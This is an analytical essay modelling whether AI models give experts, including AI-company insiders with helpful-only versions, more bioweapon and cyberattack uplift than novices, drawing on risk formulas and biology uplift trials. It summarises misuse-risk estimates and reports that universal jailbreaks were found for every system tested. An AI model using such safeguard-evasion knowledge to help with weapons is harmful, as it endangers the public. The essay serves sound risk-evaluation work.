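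*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, written mostly by researchers at Amazon, defines material uplift as the "relative increase in an adversary's capability" over what public tools allow. "Relative" seems to mean "compared with public tools", since the definition doesn't specify whether to divide or subtract. Either calculation would be possible in the accompanying study, where specialists estimated the probability that each part of a participant's attack plan, and the plan as a whole, would succeed. But the study recruited only people with minimal training, so it could not show whether an expert would gain more or less than they did. For the biological tasks, participants needed at least one relevant university-level course and could not have finished a biology degree.

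### Complements, substitutes and a five-step plan

A model complements expertise if it is more useful to experts than to novices, and it substitutes for expertise if it makes expertise matter less. The same model can do either, depending on which parts of a task it helps with.

If an attack has five steps that must all work, and success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at another, the chance that the whole attack works is the five separate chances multiplied together. A hypothetical novice with a 0.5 chance at every step has about a 3 per cent chance overall. A hypothetical expert with a 0.9 chance at four steps and a 0.2 chance at the other has about a 13 per cent chance. This expert might be a virologist who has never had to hide an order for materials, or a skilled programmer who knows nothing about the industrial equipment a target uses.

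The table shows what happens if a model raises a person's chance to 0.9 at some or all of the steps.

| Steps at which the model raises the chance to 0.9 | Novice's chance of success | Novice's gain | Expert's chance of success | Expert's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | – | 13.1% | – |
| Only the expert's weak step | 5.6% | 2.5 points | 59.0% | 45.9 points |
| Only the expert's four strong steps | 32.8% | 29.7 points | 13.1% | 0 |
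| All five | 59.0% | 55.9 points | 59.0% | 45.9 points |

A model that helps only with the expert's weak step complements expertise, raising the expert's chance of success by about 46 points and the novice's by 2.5. The absolute gain from improving one step is the improvement at that step multiplied by the chance of getting all the others right. That is 0.7 × 0.66 for the expert and 0.4 × 0.06 for the novice. Part of the difference comes from the expert having more room to improve at that step, but most comes from the expert's better chance of getting the other four right. A novice who also started at 0.2 on that step would gain only about 4 points, because the rest of the plan would still usually fail.

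If the model instead helps with the four steps the expert can already do, the novice gains almost 30 points and the expert gains nothing, so the model substitutes for expertise. If it helps with all five steps, both people reach 59 per cent and expertise no longer matters, at least for this plan. The novice then gains more than the expert by either measure.

The multiplying idea comes from economics. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) describes production as a series of tasks in which a mistake in any one can ruin the product. It is named after the part that failed in the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer defines a worker's skill at a task as the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, after that worker has done it. With five workers, output is proportional to *q*₁ × *q*₂ × *q*₃ × *q*₄ × *q*₅, where each *q* is one worker's skill. Raising one worker's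 skill therefore adds more output when the others are more skilled, so a firm with excellent people in every job but one will pay the most for an excellent person in the last job. An expert with one weak step is in the same position as that firm, with the AI model filling the last job.

Kremer's formula also shows why the choice of measure affects whether a model counts as a complement. If a model raises the chance of success at one step from 0.2 to 0.9, it multiplies the chance of the whole plan succeeding by 4.5 for anyone who started at 0.2 on that step, whatever their skill at the other steps. The novice and the expert therefore gain equally by ratio, but the expert's absolute gain, in percentage points, is much larger. The claim that a model "helps experts more" because it fills one gap in their skills is about absolute gain.

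In this example, raising the novice's chance of success to 0.9 on four of the steps adds about 30 percentage points to the overall chance, and doing the same for the last step adds another 26. If the last step is laboratory work, which models can coach but not perform, novices could remain well behind experts while models improved at everything else, then catch up quickly once a machine could do the physical part. A novice with a 0.05 chance at the laboratory step would succeed only about 3 per cent of the time, even if a model raised the other four steps to 0.9.

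The Amazon framework calls creating a plan from scratch with a model "generative uplift" and using a model to improve an existing plan "revisionist uplift." The expert's gain in the second row of the table is closer to revisionist uplift. The study gave one group of participants a day to plan without the model and a second day to revise with it. That design would suit experts well, although no experts took part.

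### What the multiplication leaves out

The steps in a real task are rarely independent. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) tries a similar calculation for making an influenza virus. With 14 hard steps and a 3 per cent chance of a mistake at each, the chance of completing them all is about 65 per cent. He treats this only as a sanity check and warns that assuming independence makes the answer too low. A surgeon who has succeeded at ten operations, for example, is probably a good surgeon and therefore more likely than average to succeed at the eleventh. Similarly, the few novices who manage the laboratory work are likely to be unusually capable or determined, so he raises his estimate of their chances of obtaining materials and avoiding the police.

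The example also allows only one try at each step. A novice who could try each step three times, with the same 0.5 chance each time, would get through a given step 87.5 per cent of the time and the whole plan 51 per cent of the time, without a model. Repeated tries can therefore make up for a lot of missing skill, provided that failures don't use up materials or attract attention and that the person can notice them, which an expert is more likely to do.

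Righetti estimates from past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters that about a third of would-be attackers who put in at least a month of work would continue for three months, and 8 per cent for a year. The forecasters' median estimates imply that science graduates' chance of making the virus rises from 0.8 per cent after three months to 7 per cent after a year, so most of the predicted successes come from the few who keep going. Righetti infers that, to raise novices' overall success rate by much, a model would have to speed them up enough to succeed within three to six months, before most of them give up. An expert who needs less time is less likely to give up before succeeding.

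*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that its protections are adequate, models the chance of making a dangerous pathogen as a function of the time a novice invests. It assumes that an AI assistant affects the risk only by changing the time required. With this simplification, a developer can count a safeguard that slows novices down, even if it never blocks anyone completely. The simplification would probably suit experts less well, since someone stuck on one step for lack of a particular piece of knowledge may not get past it however long they try.

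### Counting people as well as gains

Kremer assumed that a firm can't replace one good worker with several mediocre ones within a single production process, and used the example of two mediocre chefs who don't add up to one good one. Separate attempts do add up, though, even if most fail. A small gain for each of a very large number of people can outweigh a large gain for a few. For people whose number of attempts stays the same, the harm that a model adds is

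added harm per year = people × attempts per person per year × absolute gain × harm per success

Suppose 100 million outsiders can use a model, all of them novices who gain 0.3 percentage points in their chance of success, and 2,000 insiders are experts who gain 10 points. If people in both groups attempt attacks equally often and each success does the same harm, each group's added harm is proportional to its size times the gain per person. That is 100 million × 0.003 = 300,000 for the outsiders and 2,000 × 0.10 = 200 for the insiders. The outsiders account for 1,500 times as much added harm, although each insider gains about 33 times as many percentage points.

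If refusals and filters prevent the model from helping in 99 per cent of the outsiders' attempts, while insiders use a version without these safeguards, the outsiders' total falls to 3,000 and the ratio to 15. At 99.9 per cent, the ratio is 1.5, and above about 99.93 per cent, the insiders account for more of the added harm than the outsiders. (Outsiders stopped by the safeguards can still attempt the attack with other tools, but the model adds nothing to their chances.) Better safeguards on a public model can therefore reduce the total added harm while increasing the insiders' share of it.

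When outsiders cannot use a model, their term is zero, and insiders account for all the misuse risk the model adds, unless someone steals the model or passes its answers to an outsider. The 1,500-to-1 ratio is a reason to worry more about public release than about internal use, but not a reason to ignore insiders before release.

These figures are illustrative, and the ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. If vetting meant that insiders attempted attacks a tenth as often as outsiders, the ratio without safeguards would rise from 1,500 to 15,000. If a successful insider instead did ten times as much harm, perhaps by using a stronger model, the ratio would fall to 150. Real outsiders also include experts, and most of the experts who can use a public model don't work for the company that made it. If one in 1,000 of the 100 million outsiders had the expert's skills and gained 10 points, those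 100,000 people would add 50 times as much harm as the 2,000 insiders.

### An estimate with three groups

Righetti's report applies this kind of formula to the threat of an individual or very small group engineering a virus to start an epidemic. He multiplies the number of people with the money to try, the share who could make the virus, the share who would get past practical obstacles such as detection, the yearly rate of attempts, the chance that a released virus spreads widely, and the deaths if it does. He then imagines a future model that would help 10 per cent more science graduates make an influenza virus within three months, and also help them plan an attack.

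The table gives his central estimates for the laboratory stage and the gains calculated from them. "Biology PhDs" have a doctorate in laboratory biology, and "science graduates" have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

| Group | People worldwide | Could make the virus now | Could with the model | Relative gain | Absolute gain | Additional people able to make it |
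|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 2 times | 20 points | 30,000 |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 11 times | 10 points | 2 million |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 10 times | 0.9 points | 1.8 million |

The PhDs have the smallest relative gain and the largest absolute gain, and are by far the smallest group in the last column. Of these gains, only the graduates' is part of the scenario's definition. Righetti supposes that a model strong enough to help graduates this much might also help PhDs, "even if the effect on their capacity is smaller", and so doubles the PhDs' chance. In percentage points, however, the PhDs' gain is twice the graduates'.

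Accounting for attempt rates raises the experts' share of the risk. Righetti assumes that each year 0.3 in a million biology PhDs would try to make a virus as a weapon, ten times the rate for science graduates and thirty times the rate for everyone else. Experts may be more aware that such an attack is possible, and people are more likely to try something they expect to work. He estimates that the annual chance of an attack is currently about 0.35 per cent from PhDs, 0.1 per cent from graduates and 0.05 per cent from everyone else, so the 150,000 PhDs account for most of it. His central estimates for the scenario imply that the PhDs' share would fall to about a fifth, because the model would make so many graduates capable of an attack.

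The scenario raises the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the 14,000 figure is about 1,000 to 305,000.

Righetti's attempt rate also allows a rough estimate of the insiders' term. If a company had 2,000 staff who were as able and as inclined to make a virus as biology PhDs, and an unreleased model raised each one's chance of success by 10 percentage points, the model would add about one success every 17,000 years, ignoring practical obstacles. With Righetti's 20 per cent chance that a released virus spreads and 2.5 million deaths if it does, that is about 30 expected deaths a year. His range for the PhDs' attempt rate alone would put the figure anywhere from 3 to 300. Few AI company staff have that laboratory skill, so the real figure for biology is probably lower. Even a catastrophe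 this unlikely could justify expensive precautions because it would kill so many people.

### Changes in attempts and harm

The formula holds the number of attempts fixed, as does the example safety case for misuse safeguards. But a model could lead people to make more attempts. In Righetti's scenario, PhDs attempt attacks at the same rate as before, while graduates and everyone else attempt them twice as often because they know the model makes success more likely.

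An additional attempt does far more expected harm when an expert makes it. With the earlier invented numbers, an attempt using the model has a 30 per cent chance of success for an expert and 0.4 per cent for a novice, so one more expert attempt does as much expected harm as 75 more novice attempts. An unreleased model that tempted a single expert insider to act could increase the danger by more than the absolute gain suggests, because the whole 30 per cent would be added risk.

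For hacking, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report led by the organisation SaferAI, covers nine types of cyberattack and estimates AI's effect on all four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. The AI models then available raised the estimated total risk for seven of the nine types. No factor dominated, and neither low-level nor high-level attackers consistently gained more. Who gains more therefore seems to depend on the type of attack, as the five-step example suggests. Human specialists estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine types, so much of this rests on estimates by language models playing the part of experts. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

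### Inputs that nobody has measured

The number of people is the input with the best evidence. Righetti judges that there is good evidence on how many people hold each kind of degree. A developer could also count the staff who can use its unreleased models.

Nobody has measured how often people attempt such attacks. Righetti found this the hardest of his inputs to estimate, and the top of his range for each group is at least 100 times the bottom. Public records miss plots that failed early or that police kept quiet. They show only about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or about 0.3 a year, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it. The nine cybersecurity experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted likewise disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the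 chance of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent, while the other three quantities have no upper limit.

The insider's absolute gain is also unmeasured. Trials have tested novices and experts on parts of harmful tasks, but no published trial has compared AI company staff using an unreleased, helpful-only model with similar people using the best public model across a whole attack. Nor has anyone measured what share of serious outside attempts safeguards stop. Developers can count the requests they refuse, but a 99 per cent refusal rate may not mean that 99 per cent of attackers fail, because the people developers most need to stop may keep trying until something works.

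Estimates of the harm from a successful attack are guesses when no such attack has ever happened. Righetti uses natural pandemics as a proxy and assumes the same death toll whoever makes the virus, although he notes that more sophisticated people might be able to build deadlier ones. If so, the formula would understate the harm from experts even if every other input were right. He thinks government agencies with private information could narrow the estimate of the attempt rate for terrorists in general. Even those agencies would probably have very few cases involving insiders at AI companies.

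## Whether experts get more out of a model

An expert could get more from an unreleased model than a novice through greater skill or greater access. Skill is a person's knowledge of the field and ability to elicit good work from a model. Access is what the company lets a person use, such as a helpful-only version, permission to fine-tune or a large amount of computing power. Some people have one without the other. An outside security researcher may be very good at getting work out of public models, while a new finance employee may have a login for a much stronger model and little idea how to use it well.

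A company can withdraw access, but staff keep their skill and can use it on public models. If insiders are dangerous mainly because of their access, a junior employee with no special training deserves nearly as much attention as a specialist. If skill matters more, many outsiders have the same advantage. A fair test of whether skill helps people get more out of a model would give experts and novices the same model and compare how much each group improves, but researchers have rarely done this.

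### Novices with models and experts without them

The closest experiment in biology is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, from February 2026. The researchers recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly with degrees in subjects like English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. Each usually did one long coding task, either with models or without. The tasks came from eight sets of biology problems, with time limits of an hour and a half to 13 hours.

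Participants with models could use several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The researchers describe this group as 4.16 times as accurate as participants with only the internet, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). Accuracy was about 5 per cent without models and just over 17 per cent with them, which is roughly three and a half times as high, but most answers were still wrong. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a similar odds ratio of 4.7 for non-experts who used models to write laboratory protocols.

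Models helped on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long exercise in virus design, on which participants scored 58 per cent without models and 53 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that explains the method, so there was less for a model to find.

Four of the question sets had scores from experts, who could use the internet but not AI. Novices with models outscored the experts on three of them. The novices scored 41.3 per cent to the experts' 31.0 on a test about human pathogens, and 27.7 to 22.2 on a test of virology troubleshooting. The experts stayed ahead on molecular biology, with 32.5 per cent to the novices' 25.3. These comparisons favour the novices because they had up to an hour and a half for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes.

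The researchers didn't test any experts with models, so their results can't show whether experts would have gained more than the novices did. The results are still good evidence that a model can substitute for field knowledge on questions like these. A trial comparing the gains would need experts and novices who use the same model, similar groups of each who work without it, and a run of the model by itself.

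### Why people fall short of the models they use

The researchers also tested models alone, and on most of the question sets the best model scored higher than novices who had models to help them. On molecular biology, a model alone scored 49.2 per cent and novices with models scored 25.3 per cent. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical research, the scores were 60.5 and 42.2 per cent. The novices did better than the best model only on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where they scored 27.8 per cent and the model scored 21.1 per cent. That result is weak, because a few participants found the questions online and the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early.

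One explanation is that the novices used the models badly. They had several strong models, yet on molecular biology they scored about half of what a model could score alone. About 83 per cent of participants with models tried to check the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Someone who knew when to trust a model could therefore have done better, and an AI company's staff may well have learned this from working with models every day.

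The same result can also mean that a user's skill matters less. On the question-and-answer sets, the models got their scores from one standard prompt, with no follow-up questions. A novice who pasted in the question and copied out the answer would have done as well as the model. Copying takes almost no skill, and it helps novices most because they start lowest. On the test about human pathogens, novices without models scored 10.4 per cent, experts 31.0 and the average model 41.1. If everyone had copied the average model, the novices would have gained about 31 percentage points and the experts about 10. To match the novices' gain, the experts would have had to score about 62 per cent, far above the model's score.

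Ordinary conversations also suggest that a person doesn't have to sound like an expert to get an expert's answer. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) used GPT-4 to rate 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. GPT-4 rated the user as a novice in 63.9 per cent of them, but rated the assistant as proficient or expert in about 77 per cent. These ratings are based on how people write, so they may underestimate users who ask simple questions about subjects they know well.

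But a test question leaves out much of the work that expertise might help with. Someone who understood the subject had already written each question, included the necessary details and made sure it had an answer. In a real project, the user has to do all this.

An updated version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial, led by researchers at Oxford, in which Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public ten invented medical scenarios. Participants who used one of three language models were no better than the control group at deciding what to do, and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions. The models did well when they worked on the scenarios alone. Part of the problem was that people and models did not exchange all the necessary information, and people also had trouble using the models' suggestions.

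Models may eventually do some of the prompting too. In *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026), a person or a model gave instructions for reproducing a visual layout, and another model carried them out. Pairs of models came closer to the target than pairs that included a person. People described the layout piece by piece, while most models described all of it in their first message. Describing a layout is much simpler than planning an attack, but a user who can give one model a rough goal and have it instruct another needs less elicitation skill.

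### When the users are experts

The Oxford participants were not doctors, so their trouble could have come from a lack of medical knowledge. A 2024 trial with 50 physicians suggests that this is not the whole explanation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the trial's median diagnostic reasoning scores as 76 per cent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the physicians missed most of the model's advantage despite their medical knowledge. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and doctors who have since used such models for years might do better.

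*Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compared experts and laypeople using the same model, though on tasks unrelated to weapons. In the study, 50 professional artists and 49 laypeople with similar education wrote prompts for an image generator. One task was to copy a picture, and the other was to make something as different from it as possible. The artists did better at both. They also had more experience with AI, but the researchers controlled for this. When GPT-4o wrote prompts for the same generator, it did about as well as the artists at copying and slightly better on average at the creative task, but it never did better than the best people.

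The artists' lead over the laypeople doesn't prove that the generator helped the artists more. Nobody in the experiment drew by hand, so there is no baseline for measuring either group's gain. The artists' lead would probably have been much larger if both groups had drawn by hand, in which case the generator helped the laypeople more.

A much larger body of research compares people who use AI with people and AI working separately. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 70th percentile. In the 171 results that also included AI working alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Results varied widely between experiments. AI agents searched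 for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

An earlier analysis by the same three researchers, published in 2024, suggests that experts add something when they are better than the AI at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that in those cases the person and the AI together did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Most of those experiments used older systems that only classified things. If the pattern holds for current models, experts improve the results on the parts of a task where they are still better than the model and make them worse elsewhere. A biologist is most likely to be better than the model at the laboratory work in a plan.

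Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI divided a task between them. The finding was exploratory, and the studies in which people divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways. Dividing the work would favour experts if they are better at judging which parts to hand over, but the physicians' results show that they don't always judge this well.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) gives a mathematical account of these results. It treats what a person knows and what a model knows as two sets of clues that may overlap. A person who uses the model and weighs every clue correctly will be more accurate than the model alone if they have at least one clue it lacks. But someone who ignores the overlap counts the shared clues twice, and can do worse with the model than without it. When the overlap is large, a better model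 can make the problem worse.

An expert probably has more clues in common with a model than a novice does, because the expert and the model have learned from the same textbooks and papers. This gives the expert more chances to count a clue twice. But the expert is more likely to know something the model doesn't, such as why a procedure tends to fail in a particular kind of laboratory. That knowledge stays useful no matter how good the model gets at textbook questions, until someone writes it down or the model learns it another way.

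### How much prompting, tools and computing power add

Part of elicitation skill is building software, called a scaffold, around a model. A scaffold may let the model browse the web and run programs, divide a task into steps, or have the model check its own work. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that differences in elicitation affected performance on certain tasks much more than differences between versions of a model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites an example in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 per cent of a set of programming problems with little elicitation and 62.2 per cent with a lot.

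AISI reports that in late 2024 the best scaffolds from outside developers raised success on programming problems by almost 40 per cent over the best model with a basic scaffold. Until recently, the newest model with a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best combination of model and scaffold. A skilled outsider with an older public model might therefore have done better at programming than an unskilled insider with the latest one.

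This advantage would shrink if newer models needed less help, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. The gap that AISI measured had narrowed by 2025. AISI can't tell whether this is because scaffolds are becoming less important, the test had become too easy, or developers had not yet built good scaffolds for the newest models.

In Starace's own experiment, five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered questions that required web searches and reading files, each with three different scaffolds. The results did not support Starace's prediction that the choice of scaffold would matter less for more capable models. For Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the test, the best scaffold beat the worst by as much as 28 percentage points on the harder questions, while for GPT-5.5 the difference was about 6. The 28-point difference excludes runs affected by a software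 fault, and it falls to 14 if those runs count as failures. One scaffold had different tools from the other two, and Starace ran the models without their step-by-step reasoning mode, so the differences may not be the same in normal use.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares two specialised scaffolds with METR's own general-purpose ones by measuring how long a task a model can complete with each. Anthropic and OpenAI built Claude Code and Codex for software work and tuned them for their own models. METR tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5, and neither was significantly better than the general-purpose scaffolds. If a developer's engineers can't easily beat a simple general scaffold, one malicious employee might not gain much by trying to build a better one. However, METR notes that people mostly use these products interactively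 and check the work along the way, whereas its tests had no human involvement.

Skill in wording prompts may matter less with better models. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) found that detailed, structured instructions stopped helping once models passed a certain level of capability, and could then interfere with their reasoning. Staff who had spent years learning to write elaborate prompts for older models would have to unlearn some of that skill. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, prior experience with models also made no significant difference to how much the models helped novices grow cells, although all the participants had first received the same short training.

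The effect of computing power, by contrast, seems to be growing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that tests which limit how much computing an AI agent can use underestimate what it can do. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that success rates rose by up to 25 per cent when AISI raised the limits, and that newer models benefited disproportionately. An employee who can run an agent for days at the company's expense therefore has an advantage that requires little skill. A wealthy outsider could buy the same amount of computing for a public model, but not for an unreleased one.

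AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold of a leading model for hacking tasks, which raised its success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold needed about 13 per cent as much computing as a basic one to reach a 25 per cent success rate. An expert could therefore do as well on those tasks as a less skilled person using about eight times as much computing.

None of these experiments measured fine-tuning, for which an employee needs both permission to train a model further and knowledge of which examples to use. A machine-learning engineer at an AI company probably has both, but might need a biologist to choose good examples for a biological task.

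### What a helpful-only version saves

A skilled outsider can sometimes jailbreak a public model to get the kind of answers that a helpful-only version gives its user. AISI has found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it has tested. With these jailbreaks, the models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of similarly capable models without safeguards. But the effort required varied widely. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get forbidden biological help from one model and more than seven hours to get it from another released six months later. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

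The novices in the computer-based biology study seem to have had an easier time getting past safeguards. Nearly 90 per cent of those with models gave no sign of difficulty, but the researchers based this on what participants wrote, and people who had trouble may not have mentioned it. Refusals certainly lowered some scores of models working alone. On the virus design exercise, two of the four models refused most or all requests, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. A helpful-only version of either model would presumably have scored higher.

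If a public model's safeguards are weak, a helpful-only version adds little for anyone. If they are strong, the helpful-only version saves an expert jailbreaker several hours of work, but it may give a less skilled insider help they could not otherwise have got.

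## Biology trials with novices and with experts

Several biology trials have measured how much a model adds to what people can already do. Some tested novices, on paper and in the laboratory. Others tested trained biologists, but those with public results seem to have assessed only written answers and plans. A written plan can show what a model adds to someone's field knowledge, but not whether the person could carry it out, which is probably the harder part for most novices.

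### Novices at the laboratory bench

The largest laboratory trial is the eight-week study by Hong and colleagues, in which 5.2 per cent of novices with models completed the core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the group with models and 76 to the other. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They had goals but no methods, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety filters, so the novices had some of the freedom that company staff have.

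Nine people finished the core tasks, four with models and five without. That is too few to rule out either that the models cut the chance of success by three-quarters or that they more than doubled it.

The results for the separate tasks are more informative. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, which included a preliminary exercise and a final measurement as well as the core tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The people with models also finished that task about six days sooner. Of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the tasks, 21 were reached by more people with models than without.

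Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks to get a better estimate, which suggests that models multiply a novice's chance of completing the core tasks by about 1.3, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. A factor of 1.3 would add about two percentage points to the internet group's 6.6 per cent. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

They also checked whether people with more biology experience gained more from the models when growing cells, and found no sign that they did. But 84 per cent of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point experience scale, so the comparison was mostly between novices and can't show what a trained biologist would gain.

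### Tacit knowledge

Participants with and without access to models named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the trial, those with access came to think the models helped them less, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. A likely reason is that much of what participants lacked was tacit knowledge.

Tacit knowledge is partly advice that textbooks leave out, such as which standard method tends to fail and why, and partly physical skill, such as handling tiny volumes steadily. Experienced people can put the advice into words, and a model can learn it from papers and online forums. For physical skill, a video is more useful than a written answer, and practice is better still.

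*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States that shows both kinds of difficulty. The researchers asked ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology to put a gene into bacteria and get the bacteria to make a protein, which took about three days. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

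On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five in the internet group, which worked without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the reported totals were four of five with the model and three of five without it, although the description of the second attempts adds up to only two of five for the internet group. Specialists helped anyone who got stuck, so the results don't show what participants could have done alone.

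In an earlier version of the trial, volunteers used a ChatGPT model that could process video and sound. Its instructions often mentioned a red button that the equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but participants then lost time reading unnecessarily long answers. A person who had used the equipment before would have ignored the mentions of a red button and skimmed the long answers.

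Some researchers think others exaggerate the tacit-knowledge barrier. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that makes this argument and reports that current models can accurately guide a user through making a live virus. The user would still have to do the work, although machines may take over some of it. In three laboratory experiments that the review describes, a robot successfully assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model.

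A lack of hands-on lab skill held back the novices in the bench trials. A biologist on an AI company's staff already has that skill, so the trials give little reassurance about misuse by such a person.

### Novices writing attack plans

Written trials are cheaper and can include more people. The largest, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026), had 527 participants, about 140 of whom worked on biology. Each biology participant played a lone attacker with $7,500 and wrote a plan to cause at least 100 casualties. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which participants had used a model.

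The researchers counted uplift as material only if the model raised a score by an amount that was both statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. This had to hold both when people planned with the model from the start and when they used it to revise an earlier plan. The model did not reach this threshold in the biological, chemical or nuclear parts of the study. It did for radiological weapons, and its developers then trained it further and changed its filters. When they tested it again, it no longer reached the threshold.

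The standard is hard to meet when people start from a very low chance of success. Some scores were estimated probabilities, for which a tenth of the scale is ten percentage points, so a rise from 2 to 10 per cent would not count even though it is a fivefold increase. The study found no large gain for novices in biology, but it could have missed a smaller gain that would matter across a very large number of people.

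Good instructions did not reliably lead to good plans either. Specialists rated the model's instructions as expert level in 19 per cent of the biology cases. Yet the more sceptical of the two panels that judged the plans estimated that model-assisted plans had, on average, about a 7 per cent chance of successfully delivering a biological weapon.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the most recent trial with novices. Reflection AI develops open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The company recruited 20 people without a background in science or engineering and gave them five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a past pandemic virus. Ten used Reflection's model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. They had no other sources.

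Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero. The mean score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam, but one person with Kimi K3 scored 56 points. Without that person, the Kimi K3 group's mean would have been about 1.1.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The zeros show that most participants could not get a usable plan out of either model in an afternoon. But the trial had no group without a model, so it can't measure uplift over a search engine or a textbook. The person who scored 56 may have known something useful beforehand or been unusually good at questioning the model. If novices differ this much, the average could hide the few who would be dangerous, and ten people are too few to estimate how common they are.

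### The first trials with experts

Experts took part in biology trials from early on. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the first few. In 2023, small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, but there was no comparison group without one. RAND, a research organisation, then recruited 45 people with varying experience of biology and language models. Teams with a model and the internet did not produce significantly better attack plans than teams with only the internet. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but published few details.

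OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports the largest of these early trials, which is also the most relevant to whether experts gain more. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Everyone answered written questions about five stages of making a biological weapon. Specialists scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

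The table shows how much higher the people with GPT-4 scored on average than similar people without it.

| Group | Version of GPT-4 | Gain in accuracy | Gain in completeness | Conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | No refusals | 0.88 points | 0.82 points | About 1% |
| Students | Standard | 0.25 points | 0.41 points | About 10% |

The biologists' accuracy improved more than three times as much as the students', even though the biologists probably started higher and so had less room to improve. On its face, this supports the view that a model complements expertise.

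However, the evidence is weak. None of the gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made, although it notes that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. The difference between the two groups' gains, 0.63 points, is even more uncertain. It is smaller than the biologists' gain, and it combines the random variation in four groups of 25 people. If scores varied about equally in all four, its margin of error is about 1.4 times that of a single gain.

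The groups also used different versions of the model. Only the biologists had one that answered dangerous questions directly, while some students spent time trying to get round the standard version's refusals. The students' smaller gain could therefore reflect their access as much as their knowledge. The students were also unusual for undergraduates, with a median age of 25, and about half used language models every day, which very few of the biologists did. For this reason, OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions about how the two groups compared.

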